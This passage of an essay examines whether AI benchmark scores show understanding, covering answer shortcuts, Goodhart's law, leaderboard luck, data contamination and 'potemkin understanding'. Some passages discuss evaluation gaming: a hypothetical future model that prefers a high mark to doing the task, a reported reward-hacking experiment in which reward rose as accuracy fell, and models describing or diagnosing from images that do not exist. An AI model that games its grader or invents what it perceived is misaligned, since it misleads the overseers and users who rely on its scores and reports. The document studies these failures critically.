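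The share of its score that a model keeps without the images includes lucky guesses, so it overstates what the model can do from the text alone. On a benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its score. But the questions have five options, so guessing would earn about 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both scores leaves 41.5 and 23.8, so GPT-5.1 kept about 57% of its above-chance score without the images, which is still a large share for a test of vision.

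Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on hundreds of thousands of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10%. The radiologists had not had as much practice with the patterns in the benchmark's questions, so the result is weak evidence about medical skill, but it shows that many of the answers could be predicted from the wording.

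In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested making systems explain their answers to Winograd schemas, to catch those that had no common sense. The new results show a limit to this idea. When the models were given no image, they often described one anyway, and their reasoning read just like reasoning about a real picture. An explanation can therefore be fluent, and even support the right answer, without describing how the model reached that answer.

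Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when told this than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues suggest that it stopped using some hidden patterns, though it may just have reasoned less when told to guess. Either way, this check misses some questions that a model can answer without the image.

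As a remedy, they discard every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks. Much of that may have been luck, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. The scores on the remaining questions are more useful. Gemini 3 Pro still got 73% on one benchmark of college-level questions, so it was clearly using the pictures there. GPT-5.1 fell to 15% on the microscope questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had left mostly questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, and GPT-5.1 was apparently still following the wording.

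If a model still answers correctly after an input is removed, it did not need that input, but it may still have used it when it was there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison of answers with and without the image as only a proxy for what the model does when it has the image.

This failure has persisted more than the other older ones. Models from late 2025 still did well on questions after the material the questions were about had been removed. The mistakes on HANS, by contrast, came from models that learned entailment from one unbalanced dataset, and there is little reason to expect a leading model today to confuse who paid whom.

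### Shortcuts in people, and cues that belong to understanding

People use shortcuts too. Some readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" later say that Jerry played the violin. Students pass multiple-choice exams by crossing out options that sound wrong. If we don't conclude that these people understand nothing, it may seem unfair to conclude that about a machine that uses shortcuts.

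McCoy and colleagues tested whether people also rely on word overlap. Online workers averaged only 76% on a sample of HANS, but they did about equally well whether word overlap gave the right answer or the wrong one. Three linguists averaged 97%. So people found some of the sentences hard, but their mistakes probably did not come from relying on word overlap.

The same standard applies to students and machines. A student who passed a test by crossing out odd-sounding options has not shown that they know the subject, though they may know it. We usually give people the benefit of the doubt because we have other evidence about them, such as their answers to a teacher's follow-up questions. We should look for the same kind of evidence about a machine with a good score before deciding whether it understands.

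It is also hard to say which cues are illegitimate. The word "animal" helped the classifier that could not see the captions, but a dog is an animal, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting such examples could stop a model from learning this. WinoGrande's filter removed a sentence about a monkey that loved playing with balls and ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". The cue was that a positive word, "exciting", goes with the thing he loved, but it is also common sense that animals play with what excites them.

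A cue seems to be part of understanding when it meets two conditions: it depends on the subject of the question, not on who wrote the question, and the system can set it aside when the case requires. The "not" in the argument task fails the first condition because it reflects the writers' habits and would be useless for judging arguments elsewhere. The link between sports cars and speed meets that condition, since sports cars are fast. But suppose a mail truck passed a sports car because it was going faster. A system that simply matches "faster" with "sports car" will get this wrong, while one that understands passing will identify the truck as the faster vehicle.

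Whether a cue is a substitute also depends on what the system is supposed to understand. A doctor who reads that a patient is 70 and smokes is right to consider some diagnoses more likely than others. That is part of understanding lung disease, but it isn't evidence that the doctor can read an X-ray. The difference matters if an image fails to upload. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from images that did not exist, its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

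## Goodhart's law: what happens when a test becomes a target

Benchmarks like SNLI were faulty from the start because their questions contained cues to the answers. A test can also be sound at first and become unreliable because people act on its scores. Economists ran into this problem with monetary policy in the 1970s.

Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for something they could control that moved with it. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply whose relation to national income had been steadiest so far. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, worst of all for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".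 He meant it as a throwaway joke and had only limited observations to support it, but other people took it up as a law.

The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, on audits of British universities. The psychologist Donald Campbell had already applied the idea to schools in 1976. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators while teachers taught normally, but lost their value once the scores became the goal of teaching.

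Goodhart's law implies that even a good test can become a poor one when people try to raise scores on it. Suppose a school measures reading comprehension with a vocabulary test. This works fairly well while children learn most of their words from books, because children who read more know more words and understand texts better. Then the school publishes the results, and teachers start to drill the word list. Scores rise but comprehension doesn't, even though the questions are the same. A study that validated the test before the drilling would have been correct but would no longer apply. Block's lookup-table machine is a different objection, because it counts against a definition even if nobody tries to do well on the test.

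### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing for a measure can make it stop tracking the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional case, a score depends partly on luck, so the system with the highest score was probably lucky. A buyer who gives a hundred systems the same reading test and picks the top scorer should expect it to do worse on the next test.

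The extremal case arises because a relation that holds among ordinary scores may fail among extreme ones. An examiner might mark summaries by the share of the passage's key words they contain. When students write in their own words, this mark probably tracks comprehension fairly well, but a system that copies out the whole passage gets the highest possible mark. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the behaviour changes sharply as the pressure increases and ordinary scores show no sign of it.

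Causal failures occur when someone changes the score without changing what used to produce it. Students who understand a passage often write longer answers because they have more to say, but requiring longer answers does not give students more to say. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same example for language models, where a program trained to score answers may come to reward length. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a milder version with two tests whose results usually agree. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on both may rise, but each will then probably predict the other less well.

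The adversarial case involves a second party with its own goals. Customers who compare models by a reading benchmark give a developer who knows this a reason to train on similar questions, whether or not that improves the model's reading. The second party could also be the system itself, if it can work out how it will be marked and prefers getting a high mark to doing the task. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered its own models too weak for this but expected that later ones might be capable of it.

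*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional case doesn't feel like what the original law was about. That seems right, because in Goodhart's story a relation broke, whereas in the regressional case the relation between score and ability stays the same and the buyer misreads it. But this misreading is very common, and the regressional case is the only one of the four in which the size of the effect follows from simple arithmetic.

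### How much of a winning score is luck

Let a system's score be

X = U + N

where U is its ability and N is noise, such as luck in which questions came up. Suppose that U and N are independent, that each follows a bell curve around zero, and that each has a variance of 1. An ability of zero then means average ability. You learn that a system scored x. Because U and N have the same distribution, the total gives no hint as to which contributed more, so on average each contributed half:

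E[U | X = x] = x/2

The score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 100 systems therefore scores about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5, and its expected ability is half that, about 1.8. The most able system has an ability of about 2.5 and is usually not the top scorer.

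The winner is still the right system to buy, since no other has a higher expected ability, but its score of 3.5 probably overstates its ability. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which here is to halve the score. Calculating the correction requires knowing how much of the variation in scores is noise. Choosing from more systems also still helps. The highest scorer out of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and has an expected ability of about 2.7.

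This reassuring result depends on the bell curve, in which very large errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that the noise has the same variance but heavier tails, so that most errors are smaller than before and a few are enormous. That could happen if most systems answer unaided but a few have somehow got hold of the answers. One such distribution, a rescaled version of Student's t with three degrees of freedom, has the density

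2 / (π(1 + n²)²)

where n is the size of the error. Averaging over the possible abilities behind each score gives these results:

| Score | Expected ability, bell-curve noise | Expected ability, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed test looks slightly better than the test with bell-curve noise. But above about 3, higher scores on the heavy-tailed test go with lower expected ability, and a system that scores 10 is probably not much better than average. If the noise follows a bell curve, a system that scores 10 most likely has a lot of ability and had a lot of luck. Heavy tails make a huge error far more likely than huge ability, so an extreme score is mostly evidence of an extreme error.

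El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove in a more general setting that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal under the weak form of the law and harmful under the strong form. An examiner who has seen only ordinary scores can't easily tell which kind of tail a test has, because the difference lies in cases that rarely appear unless someone looks for them.

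### Leaderboards

Researchers can estimate how much luck contributed to the top score on a real leaderboard, even though nobody knows the systems' true ability. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a larger supply. They repeatedly draw a smaller random set of the tasks, rank every model on it, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on all the tasks. They then rescale this excess to account for the smaller set, which gives an estimate of the luck in the leader's published score.

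On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to that score, so 78.3% is a fairer figure. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Their method grouped 13 of the 173 models together as leaders because their scores were so close. Across 14 benchmarks, their correction for luck lowered the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points.

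They checked the method by choosing the winners on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winners' first scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. A similar bias appears when someone tries many settings for one model and reports the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores reported this way were consistently too high.

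A developer can increase the role of luck in its score by choosing among its own models in private. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena's organisers let some companies test several versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta was testing 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

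To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could produce the gap. A company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The experiment with identical copies is convincing even though several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

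However, versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so 27 versions give fewer than 27 independent chances. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. On another leaderboard, they examined 394 claims that a model was better than the one just below it. For 391 of these claims, the margin was too small to support the claim even if nobody had hidden anything.

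All this matters a great deal to a company that wants to advertise first place, but much less to anyone asking whether a system understands something, because the answer rarely depends on whether a score is 79.2% or 78.3%. Changes to a model's training data can distort a score far more. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model on text in which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Chatbot Arena conversations. They compared each copy with a model from Meta on 500 challenging prompts from the same leaderboard, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively.

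On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the leaderboard. MMLU is a rather weak check, since nobody would expect practice at conversation to teach a model law or chemistry. Another test of open-ended conversation, with prompts from different people, would have been more informative. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) suggests that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, an explanation that fits both results.

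### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. It happens by accident because developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes benchmarks and discussions of them. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. The training data may contain the test questions themselves, the same questions in different words, or other questions from the same source as the test.

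The obvious way to check for contamination is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems from 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was no harder.

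Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But the leading models of 2024 dropped little or not at all, and even the worst affected could do a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination had exaggerated its ability but did not account for all of it.

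Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching strings of words. This misses the second level of contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that rewordings, fragments of solutions and online discussions can all remain after the exact questions are removed. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, for examples that pose the same problem as a test question or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

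They then tested whether training on such examples affects scores. For MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as short stories, they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had never seen in any form. When they mixed reworded questions into other training data at a realistic rate of 4 in 10,000, scores on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that were only about similar things made almost no difference.

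Olmo 3 improved on unseen questions, so it had not just memorised answers, and by the usual standard of held-out test data it had generalised. But its score on a related benchmark of detective stories did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. They admit that Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the detective stories, where guessing would score 24%, so that benchmark might have been too hard to show a modest improvement. The programming and logic experiments mostly gave the same pattern, though, so the conclusion is probably right for models of this size.

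Whether shallow generalisation makes a score misleading depends on what T is in "Does S understand T?". If T is solving MuSR problems, the model did improve. But if T is reasoning about what happens in a story, an improvement confined to one benchmark's style of story is much narrower than the score suggests.

### Whether enough pressure produces understanding

There is a serious argument that Goodhart's law should eventually work in the examiner's favour:

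1. A trick gives right answers to only some kinds of question.
2. So the more varied a test is, the more tricks a system needs to pass it.
3. A system that understands the subject can answer every kind of question by one general method.
4. So on a sufficiently varied test, the general method is cheaper than the collection of tricks.
5. Training and selection favour whatever passes most cheaply.
6. So enough pressure on a sufficiently varied test produces understanding.

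The two programs for falling objects illustrate the fourth step. LOOK-UP needs 100 entries if the examiner asks about whole seconds up to 100, and 10,000 if the examiner asks about hundredths of a second. EQUATION needs the same one line in both cases, so anyone who has to keep the program small will eventually switch to the formula.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that the simplest of the best possible controllers of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem supports the argument less than it seems to, because a controller counts as a model if its responses correspond to the system's states, even if the correspondence leaves information out. A table that pairs each state with a response would qualify, so the theorem doesn't distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION.

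The results on GSM1k are better support. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of having memorised the old problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data only for its largest model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns elementary reasoning even if it has seen the test. They infer this from one family of models, but it fits the results for the other leading models of the time, which showed no gap between their scores on the old and new problems.

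The experiments on MuSR show where the argument can fail. Training pressure produced a method that worked on questions the model had not seen, but the method apparently did not generalize beyond the benchmark. Variety in the second step therefore has to cover the whole subject that the examiner cares about. A thousand stories from one template do not provide this variety, and neither do live questions from the public if people keep asking the same things. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received through Chatbot Arena in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

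The fourth step also depends on storage being limited. A language model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers has room for a great many special rules, so most benchmarks may have far too little variety to give understanding an advantage over those rules. The method that needs the least storage is also not always the easiest to find. Training makes small adjustments, each of which has to reduce the error, and it may settle on a set of tricks from which no small adjustment leads to the general method.

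Finally, a test's score has to depend on right answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on legal questions and rewarded it for surface features of its answers. Over the first 45 training steps, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell. By the end, accuracy had dropped on all 16 legal tasks and reached zero on nine of them, yet almost every answer had a near-perfect score for looking like a lawyer's. Much of the loss came from the model no longer giving its answers in the required form, so its accuracy may understate its legal knowledge. The reward was also deliberately superficial. Still, training harder on such a score would never have produced an understanding of law, because the score didn't depend on understanding.

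Under these conditions, the argument seems sound, and it probably explains much of what language models can do. Predicting all kinds of text is a very varied test. But the argument supports a conclusion about ability more than about mechanism. Pressure to pass the test favors any method that gives right answers across the range of questions, and someone with a model-based account of understanding would still want to know which method the system found.

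### Secret, renewed and generated questions

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three independently built open models reached 95%. The secrecy was incomplete because they could test a company's model only by sending the questions to its computers, so the researchers kept back a few extra problems in case the others leaked.

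Secrecy prevents a model from memorising the questions, but it doesn't solve other problems. Xu and colleagues point out that luck inflates the top score on a secret test as much as on a public one. A model trained on questions of the same type can also do well on a secret set without having improved at anything else, as happened with the unseen half of MuSR. Repeated use makes a secret test less reliable too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers who test a model repeatedly and keep the changes that raise its score end up fitting the model to the benchmark, even if no question reaches the training data.

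Replacing the questions regularly deals with leaks and makes repeated testing less useful. But scores from different years are then no longer strictly comparable unless someone matches the difficulty of the questions, which is slow work. People first wrote 2,108 problems for GSM1k, and only 1,205 remained after the checks and the matching.

A computer can generate new questions with far less work, for instance by putting different numbers into the same problem, and it never has to repeat one. Zhang and colleagues object that such variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Generated questions are good at exposing a system that has stored the answer "18", but they don't expose one that has learned the generator's templates. Goodhart's law predicts that developers will produce roughly this second kind of system if the generated test becomes popular.

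For leaderboards, Singh and colleagues recommend that organisers publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three versions at a time. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests combining many benchmarks of the same ability so that their faults average out. In the example with X = U + N, averaging nine tests with independent noise reduces the noise variance to 1/9, so the expected ability is 90% of the average score instead of 50%. But the faults of real benchmarks are often not independent. If a model has practised on questions like those in all nine, averaging the scores does not remove the error.

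The simplest precaution is to choose the best system with one test and report its score on another. The luck that raised its first score does not carry over to the second. The best of 100 systems, which scored about 3.5 on the first test, will therefore score about 1.8 on the second on average, which is its expected ability. The second test corrects only for errors that the two tests do not share, so someone who has not seen the first test should write it, using a different kind of question on the same subject.

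## Exams designed for people

An exam with new, secret questions can still mislead an examiner about a machine if the exam's design relies on facts about people. Many benchmarks for language models take their questions from medical exams, or from the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils sit for college credit. Such an exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about its subject. Teachers trust it anyway because they know roughly how pupils go wrong. A pupil who believes the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

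*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept in theory, but a few well-chosen questions can rule out the ones people fall into. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same questions may rule out very little.

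### Keystone sets

The argument has a simple formal version. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might or might not be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each text it counts as valid and 0 to each of the others. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that a person might have, and F_l is the set that a language model might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

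if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

No person who misunderstands the concept would judge every text in S correctly, and S contains no more texts than are needed to ensure this.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only four ways, one correct and three mistaken. The table shows which of three poems would be haiku under each interpretation. The numbers are the syllable counts for each line.

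| Interpretation | Poem A: 5, 7, 5 | Poem B: 4, 9, 4 | Poem C: 4, 6, 4, about a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | yes | no | no |
| Human mistake: lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | no | no | no |
| Human mistake: any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Human mistake: any three lines with 17 syllables in total | yes | yes | no |
| Non-human mistake: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, or any poem about a cat | yes | no | yes |

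Poems A and B form a keystone set only together, because people who expect 5, 8 and 5 misjudge poem A and the other two groups misjudge poem B. But a system with the rule about cats judges both poems correctly and still accepts poem C. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements.

Adding poem C to the exam would catch this system, but not one that makes the same exception for dogs. This is the problem Kripke raised with quus. Mathematics teachers can ignore quus because no pupil adds that way, but nobody has comparable experience of how models go wrong.

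The main formal result is that keystone sets are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. If a model judges every text in a keystone set S correctly, its interpretation is in F_l and therefore also in F_h, so by the definition of a keystone set it must be f\*. The proof only requires that every interpretation a model might have is one that a person might have, so it still holds if people make some mistakes that models never make.

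This definition of understanding requires f to match f\* on every text. Hardly anyone would meet it, because English speakers disagree about whether "fire" has one syllable or two, and even careful people miscount. Occasional errors therefore have to count as slips, in models as well as in people. Showing potemkin understanding requires evidence that models that pass the keystone questions go wrong more often than people who pass them, not just a single wrong answer.

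### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as their keystone, assuming that people who can clearly define a haiku understand what one is. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

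| Task | What the model had to do | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an instance that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance | 0.40 | 40% |

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to complete a poem in that scheme with a word that rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. A person would be unlikely to give that combination of answers.

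The two columns of figures differ for classification because the researchers doubled the error rate. A model that guessed would get half of those questions wrong, so after doubling, a score of 1 represents guessing. The conference version of the paper gives an overall figure of 0.44, but the rates for the seven models in the same table average 0.55. Anyone who reads 0.55 as the share of wrong answers will think the result is worse than it is.

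Halving the other two columns as well would be a mistake. The note on the results mentions doubling only for classification, and the detailed figures confirm this. Each model wrote one example for each of the nine game-theory concepts, so a doubled failure rate would be an even number of ninths, but GPT-4o's rate was 0.78, or 7 out of 9. For editing, Gemini 2.0's failure rate on the 11 psychological biases was 0.09, or 1 out of 11, which rules out doubling in the same way.

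### How many of the errors were misunderstandings

The experiment's most serious weakness is that no people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks were not too hard for people, and give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. But they selected those examples to make this point, so the examples don't show how often people would fail the tasks overall.

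Some of the tasks would be hard for people. In game theory, a model might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, in which exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal (no player could do better without another doing worse). Many students who can define Pareto optimality would probably get this wrong on their first attempt. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generating examples was 71% in game theory, compared with 16% for psychological biases.

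The models usually wrote valid examples of psychological biases, but they got about 35% of the classification questions wrong. The researchers based these questions on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and treated the majority opinion of three psychologists as the right answer. In one post, a 19-year-old worries that his girlfriend is secretive about her phone, and the question is whether he shows naive cynicism. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, so some of the models' errors may be differences of opinion.

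Failures with rhymes and syllables may have another cause. Language models process text as chunks of letters and never hear it. A model might represent the rule for haikus correctly and still miscount syllables, much as someone with no ear for pitch can understand what a semitone is without being able to recognise one. On a model-based account, such a system might still understand haikus. The miscounting matters more on an ability-based account, since being able to write and recognise haikus is much of what it takes to understand them. On either account, it would be wrong to infer that a model will write a good haiku because it can define one well.

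A definition is also a doubtful keystone even for people, because pupils can memorize one. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone set might need more than a definition. For example, a teacher might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. The researchers therefore simulated longer exams, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. They report that the average rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 when the exam also required four classifications.

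They call this a modest gain, but ten right answers in a row is a demanding standard. Someone who gets each question right 85% of the time will manage it with a probability of

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

and someone who is right 91% of the time will manage it only about 39% of the time. By this standard, then, even a fairly good student would often fail to "understand" a concept. The gain from four questions also suggests that examiners should rely much more on applications than on definitions, with models as with people.

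### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that defines a concept correctly and misapplies it might have a stable but mistaken interpretation, like the rule about cats, or no stable interpretation at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own example was true. They doubled the rate of disagreement so that a score of 1 again means guessing.

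The average score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o (0.64) and Claude 3.5 (0.61) were often incoherent. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and o3-mini scored 0.03, and both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

The researchers conclude that the failures reflect conflicting interpretations of the same concept within a model. That is plausible for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but not for DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself about 2% of the time but got nearly a quarter of the classification questions wrong. It may have had a stable interpretation that differed from the answer key, or its own examples may have been easier for it to classify than those written by people. Incoherence is also a problem for the formal framework, which describes each model by a single function f, because no single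 function can describe a model that gives different answers about the same poem on different occasions.

They used the same idea to build an automatic test that needs no human marking of the new answers. A model answers a question from MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions on the same concept, answers them, and grades its answers in separate queries. It also writes and grades a slightly wrong version of each answer, which tests whether it simply approves of everything.

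In one example, Claude knew what second cousins are and wrote a new question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two are third cousins, since the brothers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both. It then marked its own answer wrong.

On average, the failure rate on this test was 0.62, so the models' grades were wrong by their own standards about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and if it approves a wrong answer, the test misses the error. This gives a lower bound on errors, but not all errors are misunderstandings of the concept. A model might make an arithmetic mistake, or fail to make the "slightly wrong" answer actually wrong. The results for o3-mini suggest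 that such errors matter, since it hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples but scored 0.66 here, slightly worse than average.

### Whether people's mistakes are few and structured

The best evidence that human mistakes are structured comes from physics teaching. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, report that students begin physics with a settled system of common-sense beliefs about motion. Most of these beliefs conflict with Newton's physics, and conventional teaching does little to change them. Their multiple-choice test, also called the Force Concept Inventory, offers these beliefs as wrong answers.

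In one question, a truck hits a small car, and the right answer is that each exerts the same amount of force on the other. A student who thinks only the more powerful object exerts force can choose the option in which the truck pushes the car and the car does not push back. In another option, neither exerts a force and the car gets smashed simply because it is in the way. A student's wrong answer therefore shows which belief the student has, and the test works only if many students share the same few beliefs.

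The inventory also gives a reason not to trust exams too readily. Students passed introductory physics courses even though conventional teaching left most of their beliefs about force unchanged. The ordinary exams in those courses were evidently not keystone sets for the concept of force, although many teachers must have thought they were.

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes an even clearer case. Benny was a twelve-year-old who learned mathematics through a programme called Individually Prescribed Instruction. Pupils worked alone through booklets and, according to Penn State World Campus course notes, took mastery tests to confirm whether they could go on. Erlwanger was visiting the class to help struggling pupils, and Benny did not seem to be one of them. He was progressing faster than average, and his teacher considered him one of her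 best pupils. She assumed that he could not have got so far without adequate understanding.

When Erlwanger interviewed Benny, he found that Benny had been passing with rules of his own. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 5/10 became 1.5. By this rule, 4/11 and 11/4 both become 1.5. Mathematics educators came to call this and Erlwanger's other case studies "disaster studies", according to *RYSK* (2011), a blog post on research in the field.

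Benny's mistakes were structured, and a question that compared 4/11 with 11/4 would have exposed this one, but nobody had listed them. By definition, a person like Benny cannot pass a keystone set, so his mastery tests were not keystone sets. Nobody could have known this without talking to him. To be sure that an exam is a keystone set, an examiner would need a complete list of the ways people misunderstand the subject, and no such list exists. Even for people, then, passing an exam is only evidence of understanding. It is fairly good evidence because teachers have seen many pupils and few of them turn out to be like Benny.

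### Whether models make the same mistakes

A keystone set can fail as a test for models only if models make mistakes that people don't. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models' mistakes with students' on 3,202 exam questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones, using data on how many students had picked each answer. When a model chose wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% if it had picked among the wrong options at random. When the researchers instead measured how likely the model was to produce each answer without seeing the others, the figure fell to 39% to 44%.

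Even 49% is higher than it sounds, because students don't all make the same mistake either. Liu and colleagues explain their scoring with an example in which 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options. In that example, only 46% of the students who get the question wrong (30 out of 65) choose the most common wrong answer.

The models' mistakes were therefore fairly human, at least on these questions. But a multiple-choice exam can reveal only the mistakes its writers included as options, and they had students in mind. If a model used a rule about cats, the exam couldn't reveal it. The study is evidence that models share many human misunderstandings, but it can't show that they have no others.

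### Results from newer models

The models in the potemkin experiment are obsolete, but several 2026 studies found similar gaps on other tasks. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) presented 15 models with 400 scenarios about human rights and the constraints people live under. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5 for comprehension of the situation and, separately, for reasoning about what the situation permitted. All 15 models scored lower on reasoning. The gap was between 28% and 37% for the four weakest models but only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, which scored 4.41 for comprehension and 4.17 for reasoning. A 4 may be harder to earn on one scale than on the other, so the size of a single gap doesn't mean much, but the shrinking of the gap as models get stronger is more informative.

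This trend counts against a stronger claim in *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), that the architecture of language models causes the gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out. If architecture were the whole explanation, better models of the same general kind should not come so close to closing that gap.

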